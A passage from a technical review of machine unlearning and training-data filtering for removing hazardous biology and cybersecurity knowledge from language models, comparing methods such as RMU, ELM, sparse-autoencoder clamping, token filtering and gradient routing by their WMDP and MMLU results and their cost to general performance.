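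Gandikota and colleagues compared ELM with RMU and with Representation Noising (RepNoise), which raises the loss on harmful text and pushes the model's representations of that text towards random noise. The last column shows their fluency measure, described below.

| Model | Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench | Reverse perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 | 7.3 | 6.0 |
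| | RMU | 30.5 | 27.3 | 57.5 | 7.2 | 24.8 |
| | RepNoise | 29.7 | 37.7 | 53.3 | 6.6 | 25.0 |
| | ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 7.1 | 10.9 |
| Llama3-8B | Original | 71.2 | 45.3 | 62.1 | 5.6 | 9.1 |
| | RMU | 49.4 | 37.0 | 40.1 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| | RepNoise | 54.7 | 43.6 | 54.2 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| | ELM | 33.3 | 26.6 | 57.2 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | Original | 71.3 | 46.7 | 63.7 | 7.8 | 3.6 |
| | RMU | 46.2 | 31.9 | 56.5 | 7.4 | 3.0 |
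| | RepNoise | 59.9 | 44.1 | 60.1 | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| | ELM | 32.2 | 27.2 | 61.6 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Original | 82.7 | 61.8 | 80.8 | 8.1 | 3.2 |
| | ELM | 33.1 | 27.1 | 78.4 | 7.9 | 4.8 |

On Llama3-8B, MMLU fell by 22.0 points with RMU, 7.9 with RepNoise and 4.9 with ELM. Although ELM lowered MMLU the least, it removed the most hazardous knowledge, eliminating 82% of the model's above-chance score on WMDP biology, compared with 47% for RMU and 36% for RepNoise. RMU removed 59% of the model's above-chance score on MMLU, a larger share than it removed on WMDP biology.

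RMU's failure on Llama3-8B probably has more to do with its settings than with the method. Zephyr-7B lost only one point under RMU, and the instruction-tuned version of Llama3-8B, which shares its architecture, lost 7.2. Li and colleagues searched separately for the best layer and retain weight for each of their models, and chose a weight $\alpha$ of 5,000 for Zephyr-7B and 7 for Yi-34B, so settings that suit one model may do badly on another.

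ELM lowered Qwen2.5-32B's MMLU score by 2.4 points, or by 2.0 when Gandikota and colleagues left out the fluency term. They found that larger models write coherently without it. The drop shows no clear trend with model size, since Qwen2.5-32B lost slightly more than Zephyr-7B, which lost 1.9 points, and less than Llama3-8B.

### Measuring fluency on the erased subject

MMLU does not require a model to write text, so Gandikota and colleagues also prompted the edited models with text about the erased subject and had them continue it. They then measured the output's perplexity under a different, unedited language model, which they called reverse perplexity. Because this metric scores text written by the edited model, it is not comparable with the other perplexities in this reference.

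On Zephyr-7B, reverse perplexity, which is a second model's perplexity on the text the first one generates, rose from 6.0 to 24.8 with RMU and to 10.9 with ELM. These are increases of 1.42 and 0.60 nats per token in the second model's loss. This fits the two objectives, because only ELM has a target for what the model should write.

Reverse perplexity is a less convincing measure for the other models. On Llama3-8B, all three methods roughly halved it, and RMU had the lowest value, 4.1, although its MT-Bench score had dropped from 5.6 to 3.9. A damaged model can get a low reverse perplexity by repeating itself, because repetitive text is easy to predict. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, ELM's 7.4 was the worst of the three. Gandikota and colleagues conclude that ELM writes more fluently than the alternatives, but this measure clearly supports that only for Zephyr-7B.

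### Clamping sparse-autoencoder features

A third approach leaves the weights alone and edits the activations while the model runs. It depends on a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from thousands:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

The directions $d_i$ are called features, and the amounts $f_i$ are zero for most features on any given token. Some features respond to a recognisable topic, which suggests that switching them off might remove the topic.

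In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried this on two of Google's Gemma models, each with about 2 billion parameters. Their method sets a chosen feature to a fixed negative value $-c$ only when the feature is active. This subtracts $(f_i + c)\,d_i$ from the activations.

Farrell and colleagues tested unlearning only on questions that the model answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the four options. The older model, gemma-2b-it, scored 44.0% on WMDP biology, but only 172 of the 1,273 questions (13.5%) passed this filter. The usual assumption that a model either knows an answer or guesses would put the share it knows at 25%, about twice as high.

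Their first case used a single feature that responds to text about evolution and natural selection. When they set it to zero, the model still gave the right answer a probability above 0.99 on a question where the feature was active. The probability began to fall only when they set the feature to between −10 and −15, and by about −20 the model gave a wrong answer a probability above 0.99. Scores on unrelated MMLU questions did not change even at −30.

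Deleting the feature's information was evidently not enough, perhaps because other features also carry it. A large negative value instead adds a strong signal of a kind that the later layers rarely or never received in training, much like what Li and Janson call spoofing. The model also gave wrong answers with high confidence, whereas a model that had simply lost the fact would have spread its probability over the four options.

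Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the direction matters or whether any large disturbance would work as well. They used the biology features to decide when to intervene, but added a random feature's direction instead of the biology feature's own. On the newer model, gemma-2-2b-it, this caused much less unlearning and raised the loss more, so the direction mattered. On gemma-2b-it, random directions worked as well as the real ones, which suggests that disruption alone can explain the result there.

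To unlearn more questions, they clamped 10 to 50 features at once. They discarded features that were often active on Wikipedia text and kept those most often active on the biology forget set. At similar levels of forgetting on gemma-2-2b-it, clamping increased loss on 50,000 tokens of web text less than RMU did, but it lowered accuracy more on MMLU questions about history, geography, computer science and ageing.

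One possible reason the two measures disagree is that the loss is an average over tokens, while a single disturbed token can make the model get a question wrong. If the features are active on 0.5% of tokens, 99.5% of the tokens in web text are not directly disturbed. But a 100-token question has a 39% chance of containing at least one token on which they are active, if activity is random. Farrell and colleagues did not test this explanation.

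Poor separation between topics could also contribute. Zehavi and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders are trained to reconstruct activations, which favors features that capture whatever varies most. In one layer of a Qwen model, the three main directions of background text had about 329 times the variance of the three main directions that remained in the forget text after the background directions were removed. An autoencoder with a limited number of features may then merge a narrow target with broader material, so that clamping the feature damages both. Zehavi and colleagues instead train the autoencoder to distinguish the target from retained text. In tests on facts about fictional authors, this method did much better than ordinary features and about as well as RMU.

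### Results from 2026

Researchers were still using Zephyr-7B in 2026, which makes it possible to compare methods across several years. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, ran seven methods on it:

| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.6 | 39.2 | 58.5 | |
| Gradient difference | 27.4 | 26.6 | 44.4 | −14.1 |
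| RMU | 25.6 | 28.8 | 49.4 | −9.1 |
| NPO | 26.5 | 30.7 | 50.1 | −8.4 |
| SimNPO | 26.2 | 31.6 | 50.5 | −8.0 |
| WGD | 26.5 | 28.8 | 51.0 | −7.5 |
| SatImp | 25.5 | 29.6 | 51.5 | −7.0 |
| EUA | 25.7 | 27.4 | 52.6 | −5.9 |

Gradient difference raises the loss on forget text and lowers it on retain text. NPO and SimNPO replace the increase in loss with a gentler objective, and WGD and SatImp give the tokens of the forget text different weights.

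EUA, the paper's new method, uses the free energy $E = -\log \sum_v e^{z_v}$, where $z_v$ is the model's score for token $v$ before the softmax. Yang and colleagues take low energy to mean that the model has a confident answer. They train the energy to be high on forget text and low on retain text. When an answer's energy is above a threshold, the system replaces the answer with a refusal.

All seven methods brought WMDP biology scores close to chance, so the MMLU column compares them at almost equal forgetting. Gradient difference clearly lowers MMLU the most. The order of the rest is less certain because each MMLU score has a reported spread of 2 to 3 points.

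Even the best method in the table loses 5.9 points, compared with 1.5 for CUT in 2024, which looks like a step backwards. RMU allows the most direct comparison, because two studies tested it on the same model, with the same starting score of 58.5%. Gandikota and colleagues found a drop of 1.0 point, with a biology score of 30.5%, while Yang and colleagues found a drop of 9.1 points, with a biology score of 25.6%. The last few points of forgetting may therefore cause the largest losses, though differences in code and settings could matter just as much. Researchers who propose a method usually also tune the methods they compare it with, and their tables tend to favour their own.

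Reported drops in general performance are much smaller for methods that leave the weights unchanged. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) shifts Zephyr-7B's activations away from the unwanted subject while the model runs. This lowered WMDP cybersecurity accuracy from 43.1% to 26.5% and MMLU accuracy by 0.85 points, from 58.9% to 58.05%. But it targeted only cybersecurity, while the methods in the table also removed biology knowledge.

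*Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) introduces ARIA, which uses autoencoder features only to detect the subject to be unlearned. A linear classifier takes as input how often and how strongly each feature has been active so far, and when its score passes a threshold, the system answers "I don't know". The paper compares ARIA with methods that change the weights. The table below includes gradient ascent, which raises the loss on forget text with no retain objective.

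| Method | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B: cybersecurity | Change in MMLU | Gemma-3-1B: cybersecurity | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.8 | | 32.2 | |
| Gradient ascent | 27.2 | −6.5 | 26.6 | −12.9 |
| Gradient difference | 28.0 | −2.5 | 25.1 | −7.5 |
| NPO | 33.0 | −0.8 | 25.4 | −7.7 |
| RMU | 28.2 | −3.8 | 25.7 | −2.5 |
| ARIA | 0.0 | −0.5 | 0.0 | −1.4 |

ARIA scores zero because the experiment marked written answers, and its answer, "I don't know", is always wrong. A method that guesses would score 25%. ARIA's lower score is not evidence that it removes more knowledge, since the weights still contain everything they did before.

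Both models started only 7 or 8 points above chance, so they had little cybersecurity knowledge to remove. Removing it still badly hurt general performance. Gradient ascent left Gemma-3-1B with an MMLU score of 22.95%, exactly what a model gets by always answering A.

The gate loses accuracy for a different reason than fine-tuning does. The original model answers any question that does not trigger the gate, so every lost point comes from a false alarm. If false alarms are equally likely on questions the model would have got right or wrong, the losses imply that the gate fired on about 1.4% of MMLU questions for the DeepSeek model and 3.8% for Gemma. Li, Duan and colleagues traced several false alarms to features that respond to a style of answering, such as opening with "The correct answer is", which was common in the forget set but is unrelated to cybersecurity.

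These 2026 scores come from models with at most 7 billion parameters. They are useful for comparing methods, but the performance loss in a current frontier model could be quite different.

### How low should the WMDP score go?

The usual target for WMDP is 25%, but some of its questions may test harmless knowledge. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a check of 128 questions from the cybersecurity set, in which human raters judged 20 not to be dangerous. A perfectly targeted method would leave those 20 alone. For Gemma 2 9B, which starts at 58%, the expected score after unlearning is then

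$$\frac{0.25 \times 108 + 0.58 \times 20}{128} \approx 0.30$$

The same work's own method brought the model down to 37%, three quarters of the way from 58% to 30%. Its runs ended if the loss on retain text went above 3, because by then the output was no longer fully coherent. If that loss is in nats, the limit corresponds to a perplexity of about 20.

For Zephyr-7B, which starts at 42.9%, the calculation gives a target of about 28%. CUT's 24.9% is below that, so CUT may also have removed some harmless cybersecurity knowledge, which would fit the 13-point loss in MMLU computer security. The target is estimated from 128 questions and depends on the raters' judgment, so a 3-point gap is only weak evidence.

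### Why unrelated subjects need not suffer

Information theory sets a nonzero minimum increase in perplexity only for text that the removed knowledge helps predict. Knowing how a virus replicates does not help predict the next word in an essay on Roman law, so the minimum increase for that essay is zero.

A perfect gate would reach this bound by passing unrelated text to the original model and hazardous text to a model that had never learned the subject. Li, Duan and colleagues prove that, for an imperfect gate, the average damage on retained text is at most the gate's false-alarm rate multiplied by the worst damage a false alarm can do.

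Removing hazardous knowledge unavoidably makes a model worse at predicting text that depends on it, but this would barely change the average loss on ordinary text. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on the hazardous knowledge, and removing it raises the loss on those tokens by 3 nats. The average loss then rises by 0.0003 nats, and perplexity by 0.03%. A measurable rise in perplexity on general web text is therefore more likely to be a side effect of the unlearning method than a result of removing the knowledge itself.

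Fine-tuned models do not have a separate route for each subject, so whether they can reach zero depends on how the two objectives interact. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, define the conflict between them. For a set $A$ of tokens in the forget text, it is

$$\kappa(A) = \min_\theta \Big[ R(\theta) - R^{*} + \sum_{i \in A} \big(\ell_i(\theta) - \ell_{\min}\big) \Big]$$

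Here $R(\theta)$ is the retain loss at weights $\theta$, and $R^{*}$ is its lowest possible value. $\ell_i$ is the training objective for forgetting token $i$, and it is lowest when the model has forgotten the token completely. If $\kappa(A)$ is zero, some setting of the weights forgets every token in $A$ without increasing the retain loss. Forgetting the names and dates in a biography may cause almost no conflict with keeping the retain loss low. Forgetting words such as "the" causes a lot, because a model that stops predicting them does worse on all text.

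Yüce and colleagues prove that optimising the weights and the choice of tokens together selects only tokens that the model can forget with little loss of performance. The proof assumes that these tokens separate cleanly from the rest. Their experiments on fictional authors and real-world entities support the approach, but they did not test it on WMDP.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, apply the same idea to directions in the activations. They collect a layer's activations on retain text, find the directions these hardly use, and allow only edits that act on those directions. If every retain vector has the form $(x, 0)$ and every forget vector has the form $(x, y)$, an edit that reads only the second coordinate can change the forget vectors by any amount without changing the retain vectors. If the forget vectors also had zero in the second coordinate,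 no such edit could change them. Real activations rarely leave a direction completely unused, so the method accepts directions with little retain activity, and a looser threshold permits more forgetting with a greater loss of utility.

The measured losses are much larger than the subjects closest to the forget set can explain. If Zephyr-7B had fallen to chance in virology, computer security, college biology and college computer science, its MMLU score would have dropped by 1.2 points. The seven methods that Yang and colleagues tested lowered the score by 5.9 to 14.1 points. Other subjects, such as medicine, may share facts with the forget set, but their scores need not fall much, since CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's college biology score by only 0.7 points. Most of the damage in the 2026 table is therefore probably avoidable.

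Virology is different because some of the facts in an introductory virology question may be ones the developers wanted to remove, and a model cannot lose a fact for one purpose and keep it for another. The theory allows some loss in that subject, but nobody has measured how much of CUT's 29.5-point drop was necessary.

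## Keeping knowledge out during training

Unlearning hurts performance partly by creating a mismatch between a model's layers. Developers can avoid this mismatch by keeping the hazardous text out of the training data, so that each layer learns to use the outputs of layers that also lack the knowledge. Comparing the resulting model with one trained on all the text is therefore a cleaner way to measure how much the missing knowledge contributes to performance.

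The comparison is still imperfect. A filter discards some harmless text along with its target, and losing that text hurts performance too. The filtered model and its unfiltered baseline also come from separate training runs, and their scores would differ slightly even if the filter had discarded documents at random. Training from scratch takes a lot of compute, so experimenters usually train one model per setting and cannot measure that variation directly.

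### Filtering out text about biological threats

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters to test whether filtering the training data could prevent them from learning the subjects in WMDP's biology questions. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text, and the last 50 billion, for a final stage called annealing, included many more scientific papers and question-and-answer examples.

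The filter starts with a blocklist of 6,178 terms, selected from technical terms that a language model extracted from the biology papers in the WMDP forget set. Any document with at least two of these terms counts as suspect. The strictest filter discards every suspect document, which removed 8.42% of the documents from pretraining and 9.36% from annealing. Less strict versions pass the suspect documents to a classifier and discard only those that score above a threshold. Building and running both stages took less than 1% of the compute used for training. The models trained on filtered data made slightly more than one pass through it, so every model trained on the same number of tokens.

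The blocklist discards far more than it needs to. On labelled test documents, it caught 98% of the relevant ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. That share is probably lower in ordinary web text. The most lenient filter, which discards a flagged document only if the classifier scores it above 0.5, removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, or about one in nine of those the blocklist flagged. At a stricter setting, the classifier discarded a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament, apparently because the article mentioned the Covid pandemic.

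The scores below are percentages of correct answers, taken from EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* page, which documents the released models. For the multiple-choice column, O'Brien and colleagues dropped 405 WMDP questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. For the cloze column, the experimenters computed the probability the model gave each answer, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable one as its choice, without showing the model the options together. PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning, LAMBADA tests predicting the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag tests choosing the most plausible continuation of a scene.

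| Model | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, cloze | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97 | 36.34 | 44.92 | 76.44 | 47.08 | 55.75 |
| Blocklist throughout | 35.37 | 24.44 | 43.21 | 75.73 | 47.29 | 55.90 |
| Blocklist, with classifier in annealing | 33.99 | 26.77 | 44.82 | 76.88 | 54.05 | 55.78 |
| Blocklist and classifier throughout | 35.25 | 25.74 | 43.91 | 78.35 | 51.81 | 55.41 |
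| Most lenient filter | 38.02 | 29.37 | 44.13 | 77.04 | 46.85 | 55.29 |
| Circuit breaking, no filter | 29.49 | 29.09 | 43.61 | 76.50 | 45.84 | 50.50 |
| Circuit breaking with adversarial training, no filter | 27.42 | 24.44 | 42.73 | 76.22 | 51.85 | 54.92 |

The blocklist reduced the model's cloze score to chance but removed only 42% of its above-chance score on multiple choice. Either the model retained some knowledge or the answer options still contained hints.

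Outside biology, O'Brien and colleagues report no apparent net degradation. The average of the four general tests fell by 0.52 points with the blocklist used throughout and rose by 1.83 points when the classifier was added for annealing. Most of that rise comes from LAMBADA, which is a poor guide here because the unfiltered model's score on it dropped from 63.03% to 47.08% during annealing.

MMLU is steadier, and every filtered model in the table scores below the baseline, by 0.10 to 1.71 points. Much of this gap looks like chance, given the scores from just before annealing, when the unfiltered model had 42.80%, the blocklist model 43.46%, and the model with both blocklist and classifier 41.04%. If lost knowledge had caused these differences, the blocklist model should have scored lower than the combined one, since the blocklist alone discards more data. A real drop of about a point would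 still be consistent with these results.

One would most expect a loss in harmless biology. O'Brien and colleagues plot scores for high-school and college biology separately, but neither their results table nor EleutherAI's lists them. The total MMLU score doesn't help either, because so few of the test's questions are about biology.

The last two rows of the table are models that were trained on unfiltered data and then put through unlearning. Circuit breaking trains the model so that its activations on hazardous text point away from their original direction, while those on other text stay the same. The adversarial version also trains against deliberate disturbances to the activations. Both models scored about as well on MMLU as the filtered ones, although plain circuit breaking lowered the HellaSwag score by 5.25 points. A carefully tuned unlearning method can therefore have a small mismatch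 cost, at least on these tests. But the knowledge was much easier to restore in the unlearned models, so the two approaches may not have removed the same amount.

### Turning a loss gap into compute

Another way to judge a small rise in loss is effective compute, which expresses a loss as the amount of training it is worth.

Suppose someone trains a series of unfiltered models of increasing size and plots their loss on some kind of text against training compute, which gives a curve $L_0(C)$. A filtered model trained with compute $C$ has loss $L_f$ on the same text. Its effective compute is the amount with which an unfiltered model would reach that loss, and the slowdown is the ratio between the two:

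$$L_0(C_{\text{eff}}) = L_f, \qquad \text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C_{\text{eff}}}$$

A slowdown of 2 on medical text means the filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with half the compute.

Loss falls slowly as compute grows, often roughly as a power law, $L_0(C) = aC^{-\alpha}$. In that case

$$\text{slowdown} = \left(\frac{L_f}{L_0(C)}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

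The next table applies this formula with $\alpha = 0.05$ and a baseline loss of 3 nats per token, both chosen for illustration.

| Slowdown | Rise in loss (nats per token) | Perplexity multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.0015 | 1.001 |
| 1.06 | 0.009 | 1.009 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| 30 | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| 7,000 | 1.7 | 5.3 |

With this exponent, the slowdown is the twentieth power of the ratio between the losses, so a moderate gap in loss can correspond to a huge slowdown. The unit is also sensitive to very small gaps, which makes it useful for measuring side effects. The conversion depends on the curve, and real curves flatten as they approach the lowest possible loss. A slowdown from one experiment can't be converted to nats with the curve from another.

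### Filtering documents or single tokens

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used effective compute to compare two kinds of filter. They tried to keep medicine out of a model while preserving biology. They chose this task because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

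An article about a hydroponic farm may mention *E. coli* and salmonella in a single sentence. A document filter has to either discard the whole article or keep that sentence, whereas a token filter can hide just the medical words and let the model learn from the rest. Rathi and Radford tried two kinds of token filtering. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces these tokens with a placeholder, so the model doesn't see them at all. Removal is more thorough, but it leaves gaps in the context around the words the model is supposed to learn.

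Nobody had labels for medical content at the level of tokens, so they made their own:

1. They took a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of Google's Gemma 2 9B and had language models describe its features and pick out the medical ones. This left 600 features.
2. They marked a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it.
3. They extended each mark to neighbouring tokens on which any medical feature was active. All of "insert the catheter" should count as medical, and not just the last word.
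4. Running the autoencoder over the whole training set would have cost too much, so they labelled a sample and trained a much smaller classifier on it, with 224 million parameters.

To compare how much the two filters harmed knowledge outside medicine, researchers trained 521-million-parameter models on text from which they had filtered between 3% and 50% of the tokens. When loss on medical articles was equal, models trained with the token filter had lower loss on biology articles than those trained with the document filter. The extra biology loss under document filtering must therefore come from useful text that the filter discarded unnecessarily. Part of the remaining biology loss may be unavoidable, because some biology articles depend on medical knowledge. The experiment doesn't show how large that part is, because the token classifier also makes mistakes.

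At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown on medical text was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for token removal. The amount of training text in this series grows in proportion to model size, so training compute grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. Document filtering therefore leaves the 1.8-billion-parameter model about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and token removal leaves it about as good as one with 22 million.

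The smallest model Rathi and Radford trained has 61 million parameters, so the figure of 7,000 seems to require extending the baseline curve below that size. Its order of magnitude is probably more reliable than the exact number. Both figures also depend on model size, since the slowdown grew as the unfiltered models improved at medicine faster than the filtered ones.

After further training to answer questions, the filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, one from India and one from the United States. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the token-filtered models' answers to commonly searched, open-ended questions at least 10 times less correct than the baseline's. One model wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. On MMLU, token filtering slightly lowered biology scores but did not affect scores in other sciences or non-science subjects. Document filtering preserved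 performance on these subjects equally well but left the models with more medical knowledge.

### Steering knowledge into removable weights

Both kinds of filter depend on labels, and a document that slips through teaches the whole model. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested a method that is meant to tolerate such errors, selective gradient masking (SGTM). It is a form of gradient routing, a family of techniques that control which weights learn from which text. SGTM takes six steps:

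1. Before training, the developers reserve some attention heads and some hidden units in every layer for the unwanted subject. The weights of these parts are the forget weights, and all others are the retain weights.
2. They sort the training text into three groups: unwanted, wanted, and unlabelled, which is for text that the classifier is unsure about.
3. On unwanted text, they run the whole model and compute the gradients as usual. They then set the gradients of the retain weights to zero, so only the forget weights change.
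4. On wanted text, they run the model with the forget weights set to zero, so the retain weights learn to work without them.
5. On unlabelled text, they train all the weights normally.
6. When training ends, they set the forget weights to zero for good.

Earlier gradient routing blocked gradients at the activations instead of the weights. According to Shilov and colleagues, this disturbed the training of other parts of the network and still let some unwanted knowledge reach the retain weights.

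Step 4 keeps the damage from mismatch low by training the network on wanted text in exactly the state it will be in after the deletion. The network never trains on text labelled as unwanted in that state, so some of the high loss on that text may come from mismatch rather than missing knowledge. In one experiment, Shilov and colleagues reduce this problem with logit calibration, a small correction to the output probabilities.

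That experiment used children's stories in English and Spanish and aimed to remove Spanish. A 64-million-parameter model had one of its 32 attention heads and 64 of its 2,048 hidden units per layer reserved for Spanish. When some Spanish stories went unlabelled, the filtered models' loss on Spanish dropped quickly and SGTM's more slowly. The unlabelled stories mostly changed the forget weights, probably because those weights were already the most useful for predicting Spanish. SGTM tolerated labelling errors better than filtering did, but its loss on English was higher.

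The more realistic test trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter dropped only biology articles, and the strict one also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. At any given loss on general knowledge, SGTM had the highest biology loss of the three methods. The increase was spread broadly across biology tokens rather than caused by a few extreme cases.

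SGTM slowed training on general knowledge by 6%. On the illustrative curve above, that would raise loss by about 0.009 nats, or perplexity by about 0.9%. Some of the slowdown probably has little to do with biology. Biology articles are also written in ordinary English, and under SGTM the retain weights learn nothing from articles labeled as biology. Biology made up 3.7% of the tokens in the Wikipedia data that Wybitul and colleagues used. If the share was similar here, the retain weights missed a few percent of their training. They also include fewer heads and hidden units than the full model.

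The strict filter removes medicine and the other neighbouring subjects, so it should raise the loss on them. Removing only biology can also raise that loss, since a model trained on text about bacteria can better predict an article about an infection. Shilov and colleagues plot the neighbouring subjects separately, and SGTM again had a higher biology loss than either filter at any given loss on those subjects.

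### How a filtered model can beat its baseline

Filtering sometimes appears to improve performance on retained text, giving a lower retain loss than the baseline. This can happen when both models train with the same total compute, because the filtered model trains only on retained text while the baseline uses part of its compute on the unwanted subject.

Suppose each model trains on 100 billion tokens and 4% of the unfiltered text is biology. The baseline trains on 96 billion tokens about other subjects and the filtered model trains on 100 billion, which is 4.2% more. If that is worth about as much as 4.2% more compute, the filtered model's loss on those subjects is 0.006 nats lower on the illustrative curve. If the lack of biology also raises its loss on the same subjects by 0.004 nats, its loss is still 0.002 nats lower than the baseline's, even though the missing knowledge did some harm.

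A developer with a fixed budget would compare filtered and unfiltered models at equal compute, because filtering frees tokens for other text. An experimenter measuring how much biology text helps with other subjects should instead give both models the same number of retained tokens. O'Brien and colleagues matched the total number of tokens, which is an equal-compute comparison. Their blocklist removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, so the filtered models trained on up to 9% more tokens from the remaining documents, including some repeated text. General tests showed no visible loss, so any harm from filtering was no larger than the small gain from this extra training plus the noise.

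### Later experiments

Two studies from 2026 repeat parts of this work at other sizes and on other data.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRAM, a successor to SGTM that gives a model a shared core and a removable module for each restricted subject. The filtered models used as a baseline had an average compute ratio of 0.99 on the core text, over five training runs that each kept a different set of subjects. If this ratio is effective compute divided by actual compute, filtering was equivalent to losing about 1% of compute on unrelated text. GRAM reached roughly the same losses as filtering on the core text and on both retained and forgotten subjects. Its practical advantage is that one model can serve users with different permissions, whereas filtering needed five separate models.

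Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied filtering in models trained on proteins instead of text. These models process proteins as sequences of amino acids and learn to fill in hidden ones. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. The widest filter also dropped close relatives of viral proteins and removed 4.8% of the data.

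With that filter, the loss on viral proteins rose by 0.161 nats at 650 million parameters, which multiplies perplexity by 1.17. On other proteins, no filter changed the loss by more than 0.008 nats at any model size. Maiwald and colleagues also tested how well the models predict the effects of mutations, measured by the rank correlation with laboratory results. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 with all viral proteins removed from the training data. On non-viral proteins, it rose by 0.23 in both cases.

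These results match the pattern Rathi and Radford found, in which the gap on the removed subject widens as models grow. Maiwald and colleagues note that Roland and colleagues found the same pattern in language models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. A third test measured how well the models predict which parts of a folded protein touch. After filtering, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.6 points higher on non-viral proteins. The extra training on those proteins might explain the gain, though each combination of model size and filter had only one training run.

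### The likely size of the cost

On text unrelated to the removed subject, filtering has a measured effect equivalent to about 1% of compute or a few thousandths of a nat, in either direction. In O'Brien and colleagues' models, it lowered MMLU scores by 0.1 to 1.7 points, or 0.5% to 9% of the baseline's above-chance score. The seven fine-tuning methods that Yang and colleagues tested on Zephyr-7B removed 18% to 42% of its above-chance score. Those methods targeted cybersecurity as well as biology, and the models differ in other ways, but missing knowledge is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The gap supports the view that most of the damage from those methods was avoidable.

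The filtering figures may overstate how much the hazardous knowledge itself contributed to performance, because the filters also discarded a lot of harmless text. The extra training on retained text tends to make the figures too low. Neither effect looks large enough to change the conclusion for unrelated subjects.

There is less evidence for neighbouring subjects. Token filtering that targeted medicine slightly lowered biology scores, and the published tables for the 6.9-billion-parameter models do not include a separate biology score. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when given a passage containing the answer, so the loss is mainly on tasks where the model has to recall the facts itself.

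All these models are small by current standards and had little hazardous knowledge to begin with. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once their baseline passed 50% on the full set of WMDP biology questions, while OLMo-2 7B, an open model of similar size, scored 67%. A model that has barely learned virology can't use it much to answer questions about medicine. A larger model might, and losing virology would then hurt its performance more. Excluding viral proteins barely hurt the protein models' performance on non-viral proteins at sizes up to 3 billion parameters, but viral proteins may carry little information about other proteins.

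A larger model might also infer some of the missing facts from related material, which would make filtering less effective and less damaging to performance than these figures suggest. None of these experiments included the long reinforcement learning stage used for current frontier models, so they don't test whether a gap in knowledge hampers a model that reasons at length.

Some subjects are easier to filter out than others. Rathi and Radford removed medicine, and O'Brien and colleagues and Shilov and colleagues removed parts of biology. These subjects have a specialised vocabulary that helps a filter find the right text. Cybersecurity is harder to separate because the code and concepts an attacker needs also appear in ordinary programming. A filter that caught most of the cybersecurity material would probably also remove a good deal of useful programming text.

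## How overlap between wanted and unwanted knowledge changes the cost

Wanted and unwanted knowledge can overlap in the training text, as cybersecurity and ordinary programming do. They can overlap logically, when someone can infer an unwanted fact from facts the model should keep. They can also overlap inside the model, when it uses the same weights, or the same directions in its representations, for both. Researchers call all three kinds of overlap entanglement, though the word fits the last best.

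When two subjects share facts, removing one makes text about the other harder to predict, whatever method is used. If an unwanted fact follows from wanted ones, a developer must also remove some of the wanted ones, which makes every text that depends on them harder to predict. When two subjects share weights but no facts, editing one can still disturb the other, though a differently trained model might avoid this.

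*What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) measured entanglement in a model's embedding space by comparing the spread within the forget and retain sets with the distance between their averages. Every unlearning algorithm in the experiment did worse when the sets were more entangled. The proposed reason is that forcing a classifier to give a wrong answer on one example also changes its answer on close neighbours, some of which belong to the retain set. But the experiment varied the data and kept the model fixed, so it cannot separate the model's contribution from the data's.

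### Changing the model and keeping the data

Wybitul and colleagues trained six models with 254 million parameters on the same Wikipedia text, with biology as the forget set. They used SGTM, which steers biology knowledge into a small group of weights, for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of training steps, depending on the model, and ordinary training before that. They did not delete the biology weights afterwards, because they wanted SGTM only to separate biology from everything else.

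To check whether the models had separated biology from other subjects, the researchers averaged each model's last-layer representations over each test passage and compared the resulting vectors. Separation increased with SGTM on all three statistical measures. The largest jump came between 40% and 60% SGTM, so the six models fall into a less separated group and a more separated group of three each.

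They then unlearned biology from every model with three methods:

- Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) raises the loss on biology text, with more weight on tokens the model predicts confidently, and trains normally on retain text.
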